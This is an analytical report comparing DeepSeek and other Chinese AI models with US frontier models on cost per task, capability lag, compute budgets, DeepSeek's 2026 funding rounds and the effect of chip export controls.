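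For models of similar ability, the gap was much smaller by late summer. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model for high-volume work, by 80% the day before DeepSeek released the updated V4-Flash. Luna scored 59.6% on ARC-AGI-2 and V4-Flash scored 61.4%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. In September Franzen listed Luna at $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, which is less than DeepSeek had charged for V4-Flash at peak hours since August. Meta was charging $0.10 and $0.20 for one version of its Muse Spark model, below any of DeepSeek's current prices for uncached input and output. These are prices per token, so they don't show which model costs less per task, but they make a hundredfold difference unlikely.

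DeepSeek's low costs are poor evidence that it had caught up with the leading US models. The 100-fold cost difference appears only in comparisons with models that score much higher, and customers pay for that extra ability. At equal ability, DeepSeek competes closely with the cheaper models that US companies also sell.

### When the cheaper model fails more often

Whether the extra ability is worth paying for depends on what a failure costs. If index scores are treated as success rates, V4-Flash solved about 50% of tasks at 3 cents per attempt, or 6 cents per success. A model that solved 60% at Claude Fable 5's price would cost $5.25 per success, almost 90 times as much, so V4-Flash's lower reliability barely affects the comparison if tokens are the only cost.

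Most users have other costs, however. Someone may have to check each result, and that takes as long for a cheap attempt as for an expensive one:

cost per success = (token cost + checking cost) ÷ success rate

With the same numbers, the two models cost the same per success when checking an attempt costs about $16, or 15 minutes' work for someone who earns $64 an hour. If checking takes longer, the more expensive model costs less per success. V4-Flash costs much less per success when software can check the answers, as with many programming and mathematics problems.

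The formula also assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of success, but a model may fail the same task every time. In ARC Prize's table, the October version of V4.1-Flash scored 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3, while the best US models scored over 97%. If each attempt at a puzzle had a 5.8% chance of success, a user would need 17 attempts on average, which could still be cheap. But if the model can solve only 5.8% of the puzzles, more attempts won't solve the rest.

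*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) measured cost and performance on much longer tasks. Its 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft or speeding up a database, have time limits of 4 to 18 hours. Each of 14 models attempted every task eight times. There is no pass mark. A score of 0% means no improvement on the starting solution, and 100% means reaching an estimate of what is achievable.

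| Model | Average score | Token cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 54.6% | $105.08 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 41.2% | $52.12 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, 1/32 of the time limit | 14.7% | about $1.40 |
| Kimi K3.1 | 13.6% | $21.16 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 12.4% | $1.37 |
| GLM-5.3 | 11.8% | $24.83 |

V4.1-Flash did about as well as the best models from Moonshot and Z.ai in this test, at a fifteenth to an eighteenth of the cost. This is the clearest sign that its low cost per task doesn't just reflect lower ability. Claude Fable 5.2 cost 77 times as much as V4.1-Flash and scored more than four times as high.

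V4.1-Flash compares less well with GPT-6.1 Sol. When Cole and colleagues gave OpenAI's model only 1/32 of the time, it cost about the same as V4.1-Flash and scored 2.3 points higher, a difference within the margin of error. A customer with $1.40 to spend per task could therefore choose either, but one with $50 could get much better work from GPT-6.1 Sol. V4.1-Flash did best only when the budget was below about 33 cents per task.

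Spending more on longer runs helps DeepSeek's model less than it helps OpenAI's. DeepSeek's score rose by only about 11 points from the shortest time limit to the longest, a 128-fold increase, while Cole and colleagues found that each doubling of time added about 5 points for OpenAI's models. Eight attempts at a task with DeepSeek's model would cost $11, and keeping the best result for each task would raise its score to 23.4%, assuming the user can always tell which attempt is best. For about the same money, GPT-6.1 Sol could run for roughly a fifth of its time limit, and the trend for OpenAI's models suggests it would score around 30%.

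If anything, the choice of tasks worked against the US models. Cole and colleagues used four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and none from DeepSeek, to identify and reject tasks that leading models could already do well.

Their costs also exclude hardware, which matters most for the cheapest models. Seven of the tasks each come with a dedicated GPU for the whole run. V4.1-Flash typically worked for 56% of the time allowed. If it did so on these tasks too, each attempt used about seven GPU-hours. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for its own chips, that would cost around $15, about ten times as much as the tokens.

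## How far DeepSeek has trailed the frontier

DeepSeek came closest to the leading US models with R1 in January 2025, when it was at most about four months behind. By the end of 2025 the lag was about eight months, and CAISI found the same lag for V4 Pro in spring 2026. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was two months behind. Results since then range from near parity to a very wide gap, depending on the task.

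### How to measure a lag

A capability lag is the time between a leading model's release and the release of a follower that matches it. To measure it, an evaluator scores all the models on one scale and finds when the leader passed the follower's score. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is a forecast of how long a follower will need to reach today's best model.

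A follower's model rarely gets exactly the same score as an earlier leading model. Counting from the leading model that scored just below it gives a longer lag than counting from the one that scored just above. The lag can also be measured by fitting a trend line to each side's best models and taking the time between the lines. This smooths out chance variation in release dates but can hide a sudden change.

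The table applies the first two methods to DeepSeek's models, using scores from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number.

| DeepSeek model | Release | ECI | US leader just below or level | US leader just above | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | January 2025 | 139.3 | o1-mini, September 2024 (136.6) | o1, December 2024 (142.7) | 1–4 |
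| R1, updated | May 2025 | 141.8 | o1-mini | o1 | 5–8 |
| V3.2-Exp | September 2025 | 144.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 (144.6) | o3, April 2025 (147.1) | about 6 |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | 144.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | about 8 |

DeepSeek described R1 as equal to o1, but R1 scores about halfway between o1-mini and o1 on the index. DeepSeek's score rose by 5 points from R1 to V3.2, while the best US score rose by 11 over roughly the same period, from o1 to Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

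These lags are approximate because most of the scores have a margin of error of two or three points. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so two points correspond to almost two months of progress.

Epoch AI calculated that Chinese developers as a group trailed the frontier by an average of 7 months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The lag was longest in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, then 14 months old.

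Amodei wrote in January 2025 that V3 was close to the performance of US models 7 to 10 months older. His estimate seems to fit this average, but he counted from when the companies trained the models, not when they released them. Anthropic released the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, six months before V3. Amodei also wrote "close to", so by his account DeepSeek would have needed longer to match those models fully.

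### CAISI's scale

CAISI uses a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. CAISI treats each model as a student and each benchmark task as a question. It assumes that the chance of success, p, depends only on the difference between the model's ability, θ, and the task's difficulty, δ:

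p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

For its V4 Pro evaluation, CAISI estimated the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties by finding the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI gave equal weight to five domains: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

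On the scale CAISI reports, a 200-point increase triples the odds of solving a task. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 75% chance means odds of three.

| Model | Score | Odds compared with V4 Pro | Chance on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 | 12.5 times | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 | 3 times | 75% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 | 1 | 50% |
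| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 | 0.76 times | 43% |

DeepSeek's V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. V4 Pro's score has a margin of error of 28 points, equivalent to about half a month of progress at the rate US models improved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 (about 460 points in eight months). The choice of tests adds much more uncertainty to the estimated gap.

A single number may not describe a model's ability in everything from hacking to mathematics. On the hacking benchmark, GPT-5.5 solved 71% of the challenges and V4 Pro solved 32%, a fivefold difference in odds rather than the 12.5-fold difference the single number implies. Some discrepancy is normal because strong models all solve the easy tasks and all fail the hardest ones, so a total score understates how far apart they are on the tasks in between.

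### Two months or eight

On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI got these results on its nine current benchmarks:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 96% |
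| FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (software, not public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles, not public) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

V4 Pro matched or beat Opus 4.6 in mathematics and was about level in science. It was far behind on the last three benchmarks, none of which appeared in DeepSeek's report.

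CAISI kept the PortBench tasks private, so no developer could have trained or tuned a model on them. The two software benchmarks suggest that this matters, since V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 5 percentage points on the public one and by 16 on PortBench. Similarly, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI measured it at 42% on PortBench, against 61% for Opus 4.8.

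Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because V4 Pro was also 14 points behind on the hacking challenges, which are public. The type of task seems to matter at least as much. The mathematics benchmarks do little to distinguish these models, since all score above 90%.

DeepSeek does not seem to have misreported its results. CAISI reproduced its GPQA-Diamond score. SPAR Research compared 194 pairs of self-reported and independent scores and found that developers' own numbers were 5 percentage points higher on average, with no significant difference between US and Chinese companies. If both sides exaggerate equally, the gap stays about the same. The selection of benchmarks has a larger effect. SPAR Research found that the measured US–China gap varies almost fivefold with the choice of metric.

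As a US government body, CAISI may have an interest in showing a US lead, but it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. Eight months is therefore the better estimate of how far V4 Pro trails in overall ability, while two months may be about right for exam-style questions.

The same split existed before V4. OpenAI released GPT-5 two weeks before DeepSeek released V3.1. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5 scored 89.8% and V3.1 scored 89.0% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. But on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, GPT-5 scored 73.5% and V3.1 scored 40.0%.

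### Kimi K3 and the choice of domain

Estimates for Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, varied even more widely. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted the model's results with earlier estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind. Kimi K3 came first in a ranking of front-end coding (programming what users see on a website) based on people's preferences. The Decoder reports that it scored 1,679, ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 1,631.

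On the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of expert mathematics problems, Kimi K3 solved about 39%, while some US models solved nearly 90%. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a UK–US government test of hacking ability, and the top US models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

scaling01 measured Kimi K3's lag on two combined scales. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index it was 1.2 to 1.6 months. On the ECI it was 4.4 to 5.3 months, based on an unofficial score of 155.5 that scaling01 calculated from early results. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, which favors a model that is strong in exactly those areas. The ECI also takes account of how difficult each benchmark is.

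The ECI figure is the better measure of general ability, but the score behind it has a 90% range of 153.9 to 158.2, a span the frontier usually covers in about four months. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi notes that the preliminary score was exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models, so by that measure Kimi K3's progress was expected.

### Models that companies had not released

All these lags compare released models. If US companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do, the real lag is greater. The forum post *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* puts the gap between released models in spring 2026 at under two months, because Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 narrowly beat Claude Opus 4.6 on the Artificial Analysis index two months after Opus came out. But Anthropic already had a stronger model, Mythos, in February. Counting from then, the post estimates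 that the true gap was about six months.

scaling01 dates Mythos Preview's availability to Anthropic's staff to 24 February 2026 and its launch to 7 April, and estimates its ECI at 161. In July the Chinese trend line pointed to a model of that level in March 2027. That would be 11 months after the launch and more than a year after Anthropic's staff could use the model. This is a forward-looking gap, so it depends on the trend continuing, and the 90% range for the lag after launch runs from about 9 to 14 months.

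Chinese companies may also hold models back, but the forum post assumes Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it. scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing in the US could add another month to the real gap.

### Whether the lag has changed

The lag has shown no steady trend on the broadest independent measures, though it has shrunk on some leaderboards. The table's first column gives the date of each estimate.

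| Date | Model | Estimated lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | V3 | 7–10 months | Amodei, by training date |
| December 2025 | V3.2 | about 8 months | calculated from Epoch AI's scores |
| May 2026 | V4 Pro | about 2 months | DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks, as CAISI read them |
| May 2026 | V4 Pro | about 8 months | CAISI |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | about 6 months | CAISI |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 4.4–5.3 months | scaling01, on the ECI |
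| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 1.2–1.6 months | scaling01, on Artificial Analysis's index |

DeepSeek's own lag behind the frontier grew during 2025 and then held at about eight months with V4 Pro. Weijin Research estimated an average lag of about seven months for V4, according to techbuzzchina's *DeepSeek's Bet That Efficiency Can Compete With Scale*. It attributed the lag to differences in data quality, training environments and demand from businesses, as well as limited computing power.

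CAISI's figures suggest that the best Chinese models' lag behind the US shrank by two months between V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, but the evidence is weak. The two models score within about two percentage points of each other on all seven mathematics, science and software benchmarks that CAISI lists for both. Yet CAISI matched V4 Pro with GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, which came out four months after GPT-5. GLM-5.2 was better at hacking, where it matched the four-month-old Opus 4.6. But the July results leave out ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's weakest benchmarks, so part of the apparent gain may come from the change in tests.

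Open-weight models in general, the best of which are mostly Chinese, fell slightly further behind. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average lag of four months since January 2026, up from three in an October 2025 analysis by the same institute. The gap averaged 8 ECI points, a gain that usually takes the frontier almost seven months. The gap in points can be large even when the lag is short if the leading models have just made a large jump.

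The clearest sign of a shrinking gap comes from LiveBench, a public ranking based on questions, puzzles and other tasks. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's analysis of V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek released in September. The model ranked sixth in the world with a score of 81.1, while Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. That gap of 3% was down from about 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year.

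A percentage gap like this tends to shrink as scores rise, even if the difference in ability stays the same. Suppose a follower always has half the leader's odds of answering correctly. When the leader gets 50% right, the follower gets 33%, which is a third lower. When the leader gets 95%, the follower gets 90%, which is only 5% lower. V4.1-Flash was close to the leaders on LiveBench even when measured by odds, though 凤凰网 notes that only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. It was much further behind the best US models on ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 puzzles and on the long engineering tasks that Cole and colleagues set.

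In DeepSeek's own benchmarks, V4.1-Flash scores above GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which would mean DeepSeek does not trail either model. Franzen reported that early outside evidence pointed to good performance for the price rather than a clear lead in ability. DeepSeek may also be capable of more than V4.1-Flash shows, since DeepSeek (2026) calls it the smallest model in a new family and plans a larger V4.1-Pro.

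By December, Moonshot also had a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that the model reached the level of a closed US model within 93 days but trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on Artificial Analysis's index. In July, Kimi K3 had been within a few points of the top. Artificial Analysis had since added harder tests and US companies had released stronger models, and either change could explain the wider gap.

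## What cheaper training does to a lead in computing power

When training gets cheaper, a company with few chips can train a model that used to require many, and a company with many chips can train a stronger model than before. So V3's low cost was compatible with a US lead of almost any size. Since January 2025, US companies have spent far more on computing, and DeepSeek has raised billions of dollars, partly because it wants more chips too.

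### The access effect and the performance effect

Fourteen months before the market fall, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, gave these two consequences names. They describe the performance p that a developer gets from investing i dollars in training compute as:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Cheaper chips provide more arithmetic operations per dollar, and better methods get more performance from the same number of operations. Either improvement lowers the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance, which is the access effect, and raises the performance that a fixed budget can buy, which is the performance effect. The access effect can be very large. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

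Both effects appear in Amodei's illustrative scale, where each tenfold increase in spending raises the score on a set of coding tasks by 20 percentage points.

| | Follower spending $10 million | Leader spending $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40% | 60% |
| After a fourfold gain in efficiency | 52% | 72% |
| After a tenfold gain in efficiency | 60% | 80% |

If training efficiency improves fourfold a year, a tenfold gain takes about 20 months. The follower then matches the leader's old score for a tenth of the money. The leader is still 20 points ahead, though anyone who looked only at the old score might conclude that the lead had gone.

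The gap stays constant in this example because both companies get the same improvements and neither changes its budget. In practice, Pilz and colleagues write, the largest investors have raised their spending faster than others and may keep some discoveries to themselves, which widens the gap. The gap narrows when a developer publishes a model's parameters, because everyone else can then skip the investment. It also narrows on tasks where performance can't improve much further. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so more computing power hardly helps them.

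### Converting a lag into computing power

The same reasoning can turn a capability lag into a difference in computing budgets. If training costs fall fourfold a year, matching an eight-month-old model costs about 40% of what its developer paid (1/4^(8/12)). So a follower with equally good methods can stay eight months behind on 40% of the leader's budget, as long as the leader's budget stays the same.

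If the leader also spends more each year, the difference is larger:

leader's budget ÷ follower's budget = (yearly cost factor × yearly growth in leader's spending)^(lag in years)

The table shows how many times larger the leader's current budget is for different lags, assuming that costs fall fourfold a year.

| Lag | Leader's spending constant | Doubling each year | Tripling each year |
|---|---|---|---|
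| 4 months | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 8 months | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| 12 months | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 18 months | 8 | 23 | 42 |

The last column is the most realistic, because OpenAI's computing budget roughly tripled between 2025 and 2026 and the computation in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If chips double in price performance every two years, the rate that Pilz and colleagues cite, that fivefold growth is about 3.5-fold in dollars. With spending tripling each year, an eight-month lag corresponds to a ratio of 4.3 if costs fall threefold a year and 9.7 if they fall tenfold.

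The formula also works in reverse, which shows why huge differences in budget produce lags of only months. If the leader's spending triples each year, a company with a tenth of its budget should be about 11 months behind, so a short lag is not evidence that computing power has stopped mattering.

### Liang's reported figures

According to minutes of a meeting between Liang Wenfeng and investors, which leaked in July 2026, DeepSeek believed that it was 12 to 18 months behind the leading US companies and had achieved comparable results with about a twentieth of their computing power. Neither Liang nor the company had confirmed the minutes when Zhang reported on them for the Chinese business outlet Yicai in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*.

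These two numbers are consistent even if DeepSeek was not unusually efficient. With US spending tripling each year, a twentyfold difference in budget corresponds to a lag of 14 or 15 months, in the middle of Liang's range. CAISI's estimate of eight months is more favorable to DeepSeek. A company that close behind should need about a fifth of the leader's budget, so if DeepSeek really had a twentieth, it was getting almost four times as much out of its computing power. But it is unclear whether the twentieth refers to single training runs or to all the chips the companies use.

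The formula also leaves out causes of the lag other than computing power. Liang reportedly gave another cause, the high cost of expert-labeled training data. In a translated transcript published by Momentum Works, he estimated that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labeling data. He expected China to largely solve this problem within a year and thought the obstacle was time rather than money.

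### The case for the follower

Techbuzzchina argues that capital alone can't explain who is at the frontier, because leading US laboratories spend tens of billions of dollars a year on computing and are still only months ahead. Budgets for 2025 support this argument. OpenAI spent about a hundred times as much on computing as DeepSeek reportedly spent on infrastructure, which by the formula should have put DeepSeek 22 months behind. The measured lag at the end of the year was about eight months.

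Part of the discrepancy probably comes from what the budgets cover. DeepSeek's excludes any chips High-Flyer supplied, while OpenAI's also pays for serving far more users and for products such as video generators. Liang reportedly told investors that DeepSeek would not build those, because they had little to do with intelligence (界面新闻 (2026), *DeepSeek融资会议实录*). Learning from the leaders' results, and perhaps from their models' outputs, could account for some of the rest. But better engineering may well have contributed, and the follower's case is strongest if the leaders lack the same skills. Liang claimed in the Momentum Works transcript that they do, giving DeepSeek a structural cost advantage, because US companies had no need to economize and so never became good at it.

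More efficient training methods help a follower catch up only until the leader adopts them too. If costs fall fourfold and US spending triples each year, methods that make only the follower ten times as efficient let it make up about 11 months. DeepSeek publishes its methods, and Patel and colleagues expected Western laboratories to copy any published improvement "almost immediately". Liang reportedly offered to explain to competitors such as Alibaba and Moonshot how to reproduce DeepSeek's results. This openness helps Chinese companies catch up with one another, but it gives DeepSeek no lasting advantage over OpenAI.

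The follower has a more durable hope of catching up on tasks where performance has a ceiling. On school competition mathematics, V4 Pro and the best US models all score above 90%, and a customer who needs only that has little reason to pay for a model trained on more chips. But ceilings may not matter for general ability. Liang reportedly saw no limit to what larger models could do, at China's current level or at America's.

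R1 benefited from unusual timing. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains. Several companies with a strong base model could therefore build good reasoning models for little money. He predicted this would end once they all spent more. Patel and colleagues also expected followers to take longer to match new reasoning models. They were right about DeepSeek, whose lag at least doubled during 2025.

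### What happened to demand for chips

The investors who sold Nvidia's shares feared that efficiency would reduce demand for chips. If each task needs a quarter of the computing power and people do the same number of tasks, they need a quarter of the chips. The usual reply was the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Patel and colleagues thought people were exaggerating the paradox, but they considered it closer to reality than the fear of a glut. They pointed out that prices for H100s and H200s were already rising.

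Amodei argued instead that companies put the savings from cheaper training into building better models, because a more intelligent model is so valuable. He called the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling".

A month after its shares fell, Nvidia announced record annual revenue of $130.5 billion, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called demand for its new Blackwell chips extraordinary (Fortune, 2025). The revenue doesn't show whether demand changed after the fall, because Nvidia's financial year had ended on 26 January, the day before. Huang also had a commercial interest in describing demand as strong.

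Later spending is much better evidence. OpenAI's yearly computing budget grew about sevenfold between 2024 and 2026, to about $50 billion. Anthropic reportedly agreed to pay SpaceX about $15 billion a year for computing power, according to techbuzzchina. *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？* (张经纬, 2026) cites an October report by the investment firm a16z that rental prices for Nvidia's H200 and B200 chips rose markedly during 2026. The H200 is from the older Hopper generation, so it should have been among the first chips to lose value in a glut.

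The investors' forecast was therefore wrong. Amodei and Patel and colleagues were right that spending would rise, but the figures don't prove that cheaper training caused the increase, since OpenAI might have spent as much without it.

Liang reportedly told investors that in DeepSeek's price range, doubling the price hardly changes how many tokens customers use, which counts against the simplest version of the Jevons argument. If he is right, DeepSeek's cut to a quarter of the old price can't have increased use by much either, and the growth in demand must have come mostly from what newer models can do, especially as agents. That fits Amodei's explanation better, since he expected companies to pay for more intelligence rather than for more use of the same models.

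### DeepSeek's first outside money

DeepSeek also spent more as its models became more efficient. In the first seven months of 2026, it spent nine times as much on infrastructure as in all of 2025. In June, techbuzzchina cited an estimate that the company spent $300 million to $500 million a year, and described its new funding as a reserve that would mainly help it keep its researchers. By the end of July, DeepSeek had reportedly spent more than three times the top of that range on infrastructure alone.

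In spring 2026 DeepSeek raised money from outside investors for the first time. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek eyes US$70 billion valuation and Shanghai IPO*, attributes the change to surging computing costs. A second funding round followed within months.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as complete | Late May or June 2026 | October 2026 |
| Amount | Over 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) | 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) |
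| Valuation before the new money | 367.5 billion yuan | At least 480 billion yuan (target in July) |
| From Tencent, an internet company | 10 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |
| From CATL, a battery maker, and its affiliates | 5 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |
| Share from state investors | 2% | 27% |

Liang put in 20 billion yuan himself in the first round, more than any other investor. Most of the others hold their shares through partnerships that he controls, have no vote, and can't sell for five years, according to 黄.

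DeepSeek suspended its second funding round in July, partly because Liang was frustrated by the leak, according to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026). The round resumed in August. The Information reported that DeepSeek doubled its target midway through, partly because prices for Nvidia's best chips kept rising and partly to protect itself in case the AI boom turned out to be a bubble (cited in DoNews, 2026, *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光*). DeepSeek had not disclosed details of the round by 20 November, but company registration records list many of the investors, including Tencent and CATL (Yicai, *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*).

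The two rounds together raised about $23 billion, less than half of OpenAI's computing budget for 2026.

According to 界面新闻, Liang explained what he needed the money for by saying that DeepSeek believes in scaling, meaning that larger models trained on more data work better. He said that only a lack of computing power stops the company from doing more. Talk of scaling reaching its limits might apply to Silicon Valley, he said, but Chinese companies had never got that far. He also thought that a shortage of chips holds researchers back because they can run fewer experiments and so learn less.

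In May he had told investors that keeping his team together mattered more than money or resources. The two statements are compatible, because losing researchers was the greatest danger to DeepSeek and computing power was the greatest difference between it and its US rivals. He had a reason to stress the shortage to people he was asking for money, but the company's later spending suggests he meant it.

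One of his claims needs qualifying. According to Zhang, Liang said that the largest models have about 800 billion active parameters and that DeepSeek couldn't afford to train one even if it spent all its new funding on computing power. With V3's number of training tokens and chip speed, the final training run would take:

2.664 million GPU-hours × (800 ÷ 37) ≈ 58 million GPU-hours

That would cost about $115 million at $2 per GPU-hour, which DeepSeek could easily afford. If the amount of training data grew in proportion to the model, the cost would be about $2.5 billion. Experiments usually cost several times as much as the final run, so the whole project could then exceed the $7.4 billion of the first round. Liang's claim is plausible if he was counting the development of such a model and not just one run.

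### Two readings of the export controls

The US government restricted chip sales to hold back Chinese AI, and a Chinese company then came close to the best US models. Many people took this as proof that the controls had failed. Fan and Li still wrote in July 2026 that DeepSeek's breakthrough had shown Chinese companies could compete despite the restrictions. This argument doesn't depend on smuggled chips, since Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the rules. The access effect also weakens any limit on chips over time. If costs fall fourfold a year, a run that needed 2,048 chips in late 2024 would need the equivalent of about 500 a year later.

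The opposite reading is that the controls had not yet taken full effect. High-Flyer bought its A100s before there were any restrictions, and Amodei thought DeepSeek had probably received its H800s before the US banned their sale to China in October 2023. Patel and colleagues called this lag "the key" to how DeepSeek had built such a large cluster. Amodei also didn't believe the controls were ever meant to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China. He expected the most advanced models of 2026 and 2027 to need millions of chips, and argued that smugglers might hide $1 billion of trade but could hardly hide $10 billion or $100 billion.

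V3 needed too few chips to settle the dispute, so later events are a better test. If the controls had failed, DeepSeek should have been able to keep up as US companies built larger clusters. If they were merely late, the gap in chips should have widened, as Amodei predicted. In January 2025 he guessed that the major US companies had two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek. The 2026 minutes imply a twentyfold difference in computing power, which seems to support him.

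But Amodei relied on SemiAnalysis's estimate that DeepSeek had 50,000 Hopper chips, which may have been wrong. According to Zhang's account of the minutes, DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. Unless DeepSeek was also using High-Flyer's chips and Liang left them out, it had far fewer in January 2025 than Amodei believed. In that case, the gap grew less than the two ratios suggest, and he was wrong to write that DeepSeek was not substantially more constrained than US companies.

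The controls were also far from fully effective. Liang reportedly told investors that DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips" and therefore needed Huawei's chips less than larger Chinese companies did (ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*). Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950s. Epoch AI estimates that each has about half the performance of an H100, so the allocation is equivalent to roughly 8,000 H100s. Epoch also estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and that its chips will remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

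The minutes give a more optimistic account, in which Huawei's SuperPod, a system that links many Ascend chips, is comparable to Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems in performance and price and is limited mainly by production capacity. DeepSeek may test this with V5, its next major model, which it plans to pre-train on Ascend chips and release in 2027, according to 张经纬.

On this evidence, chip controls can't stop a Chinese company from reaching a level that US companies reached a year earlier, because the access effect keeps lowering the number of chips it needs. The controls can limit how far the company gets beyond that level, and DeepSeek's difficulty training the largest models suggests that they do.

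Chinese companies could also get around the controls by using Nvidia chips in data centers abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely. Going from six months to twelve would add about three months to its average lag, even if each new model came out as close to the frontier as before, because its newest model would be older on average. The effect on DeepSeek, which rents some of its servers, is harder to predict because the reported spending figures don't show how many of those servers are abroad.
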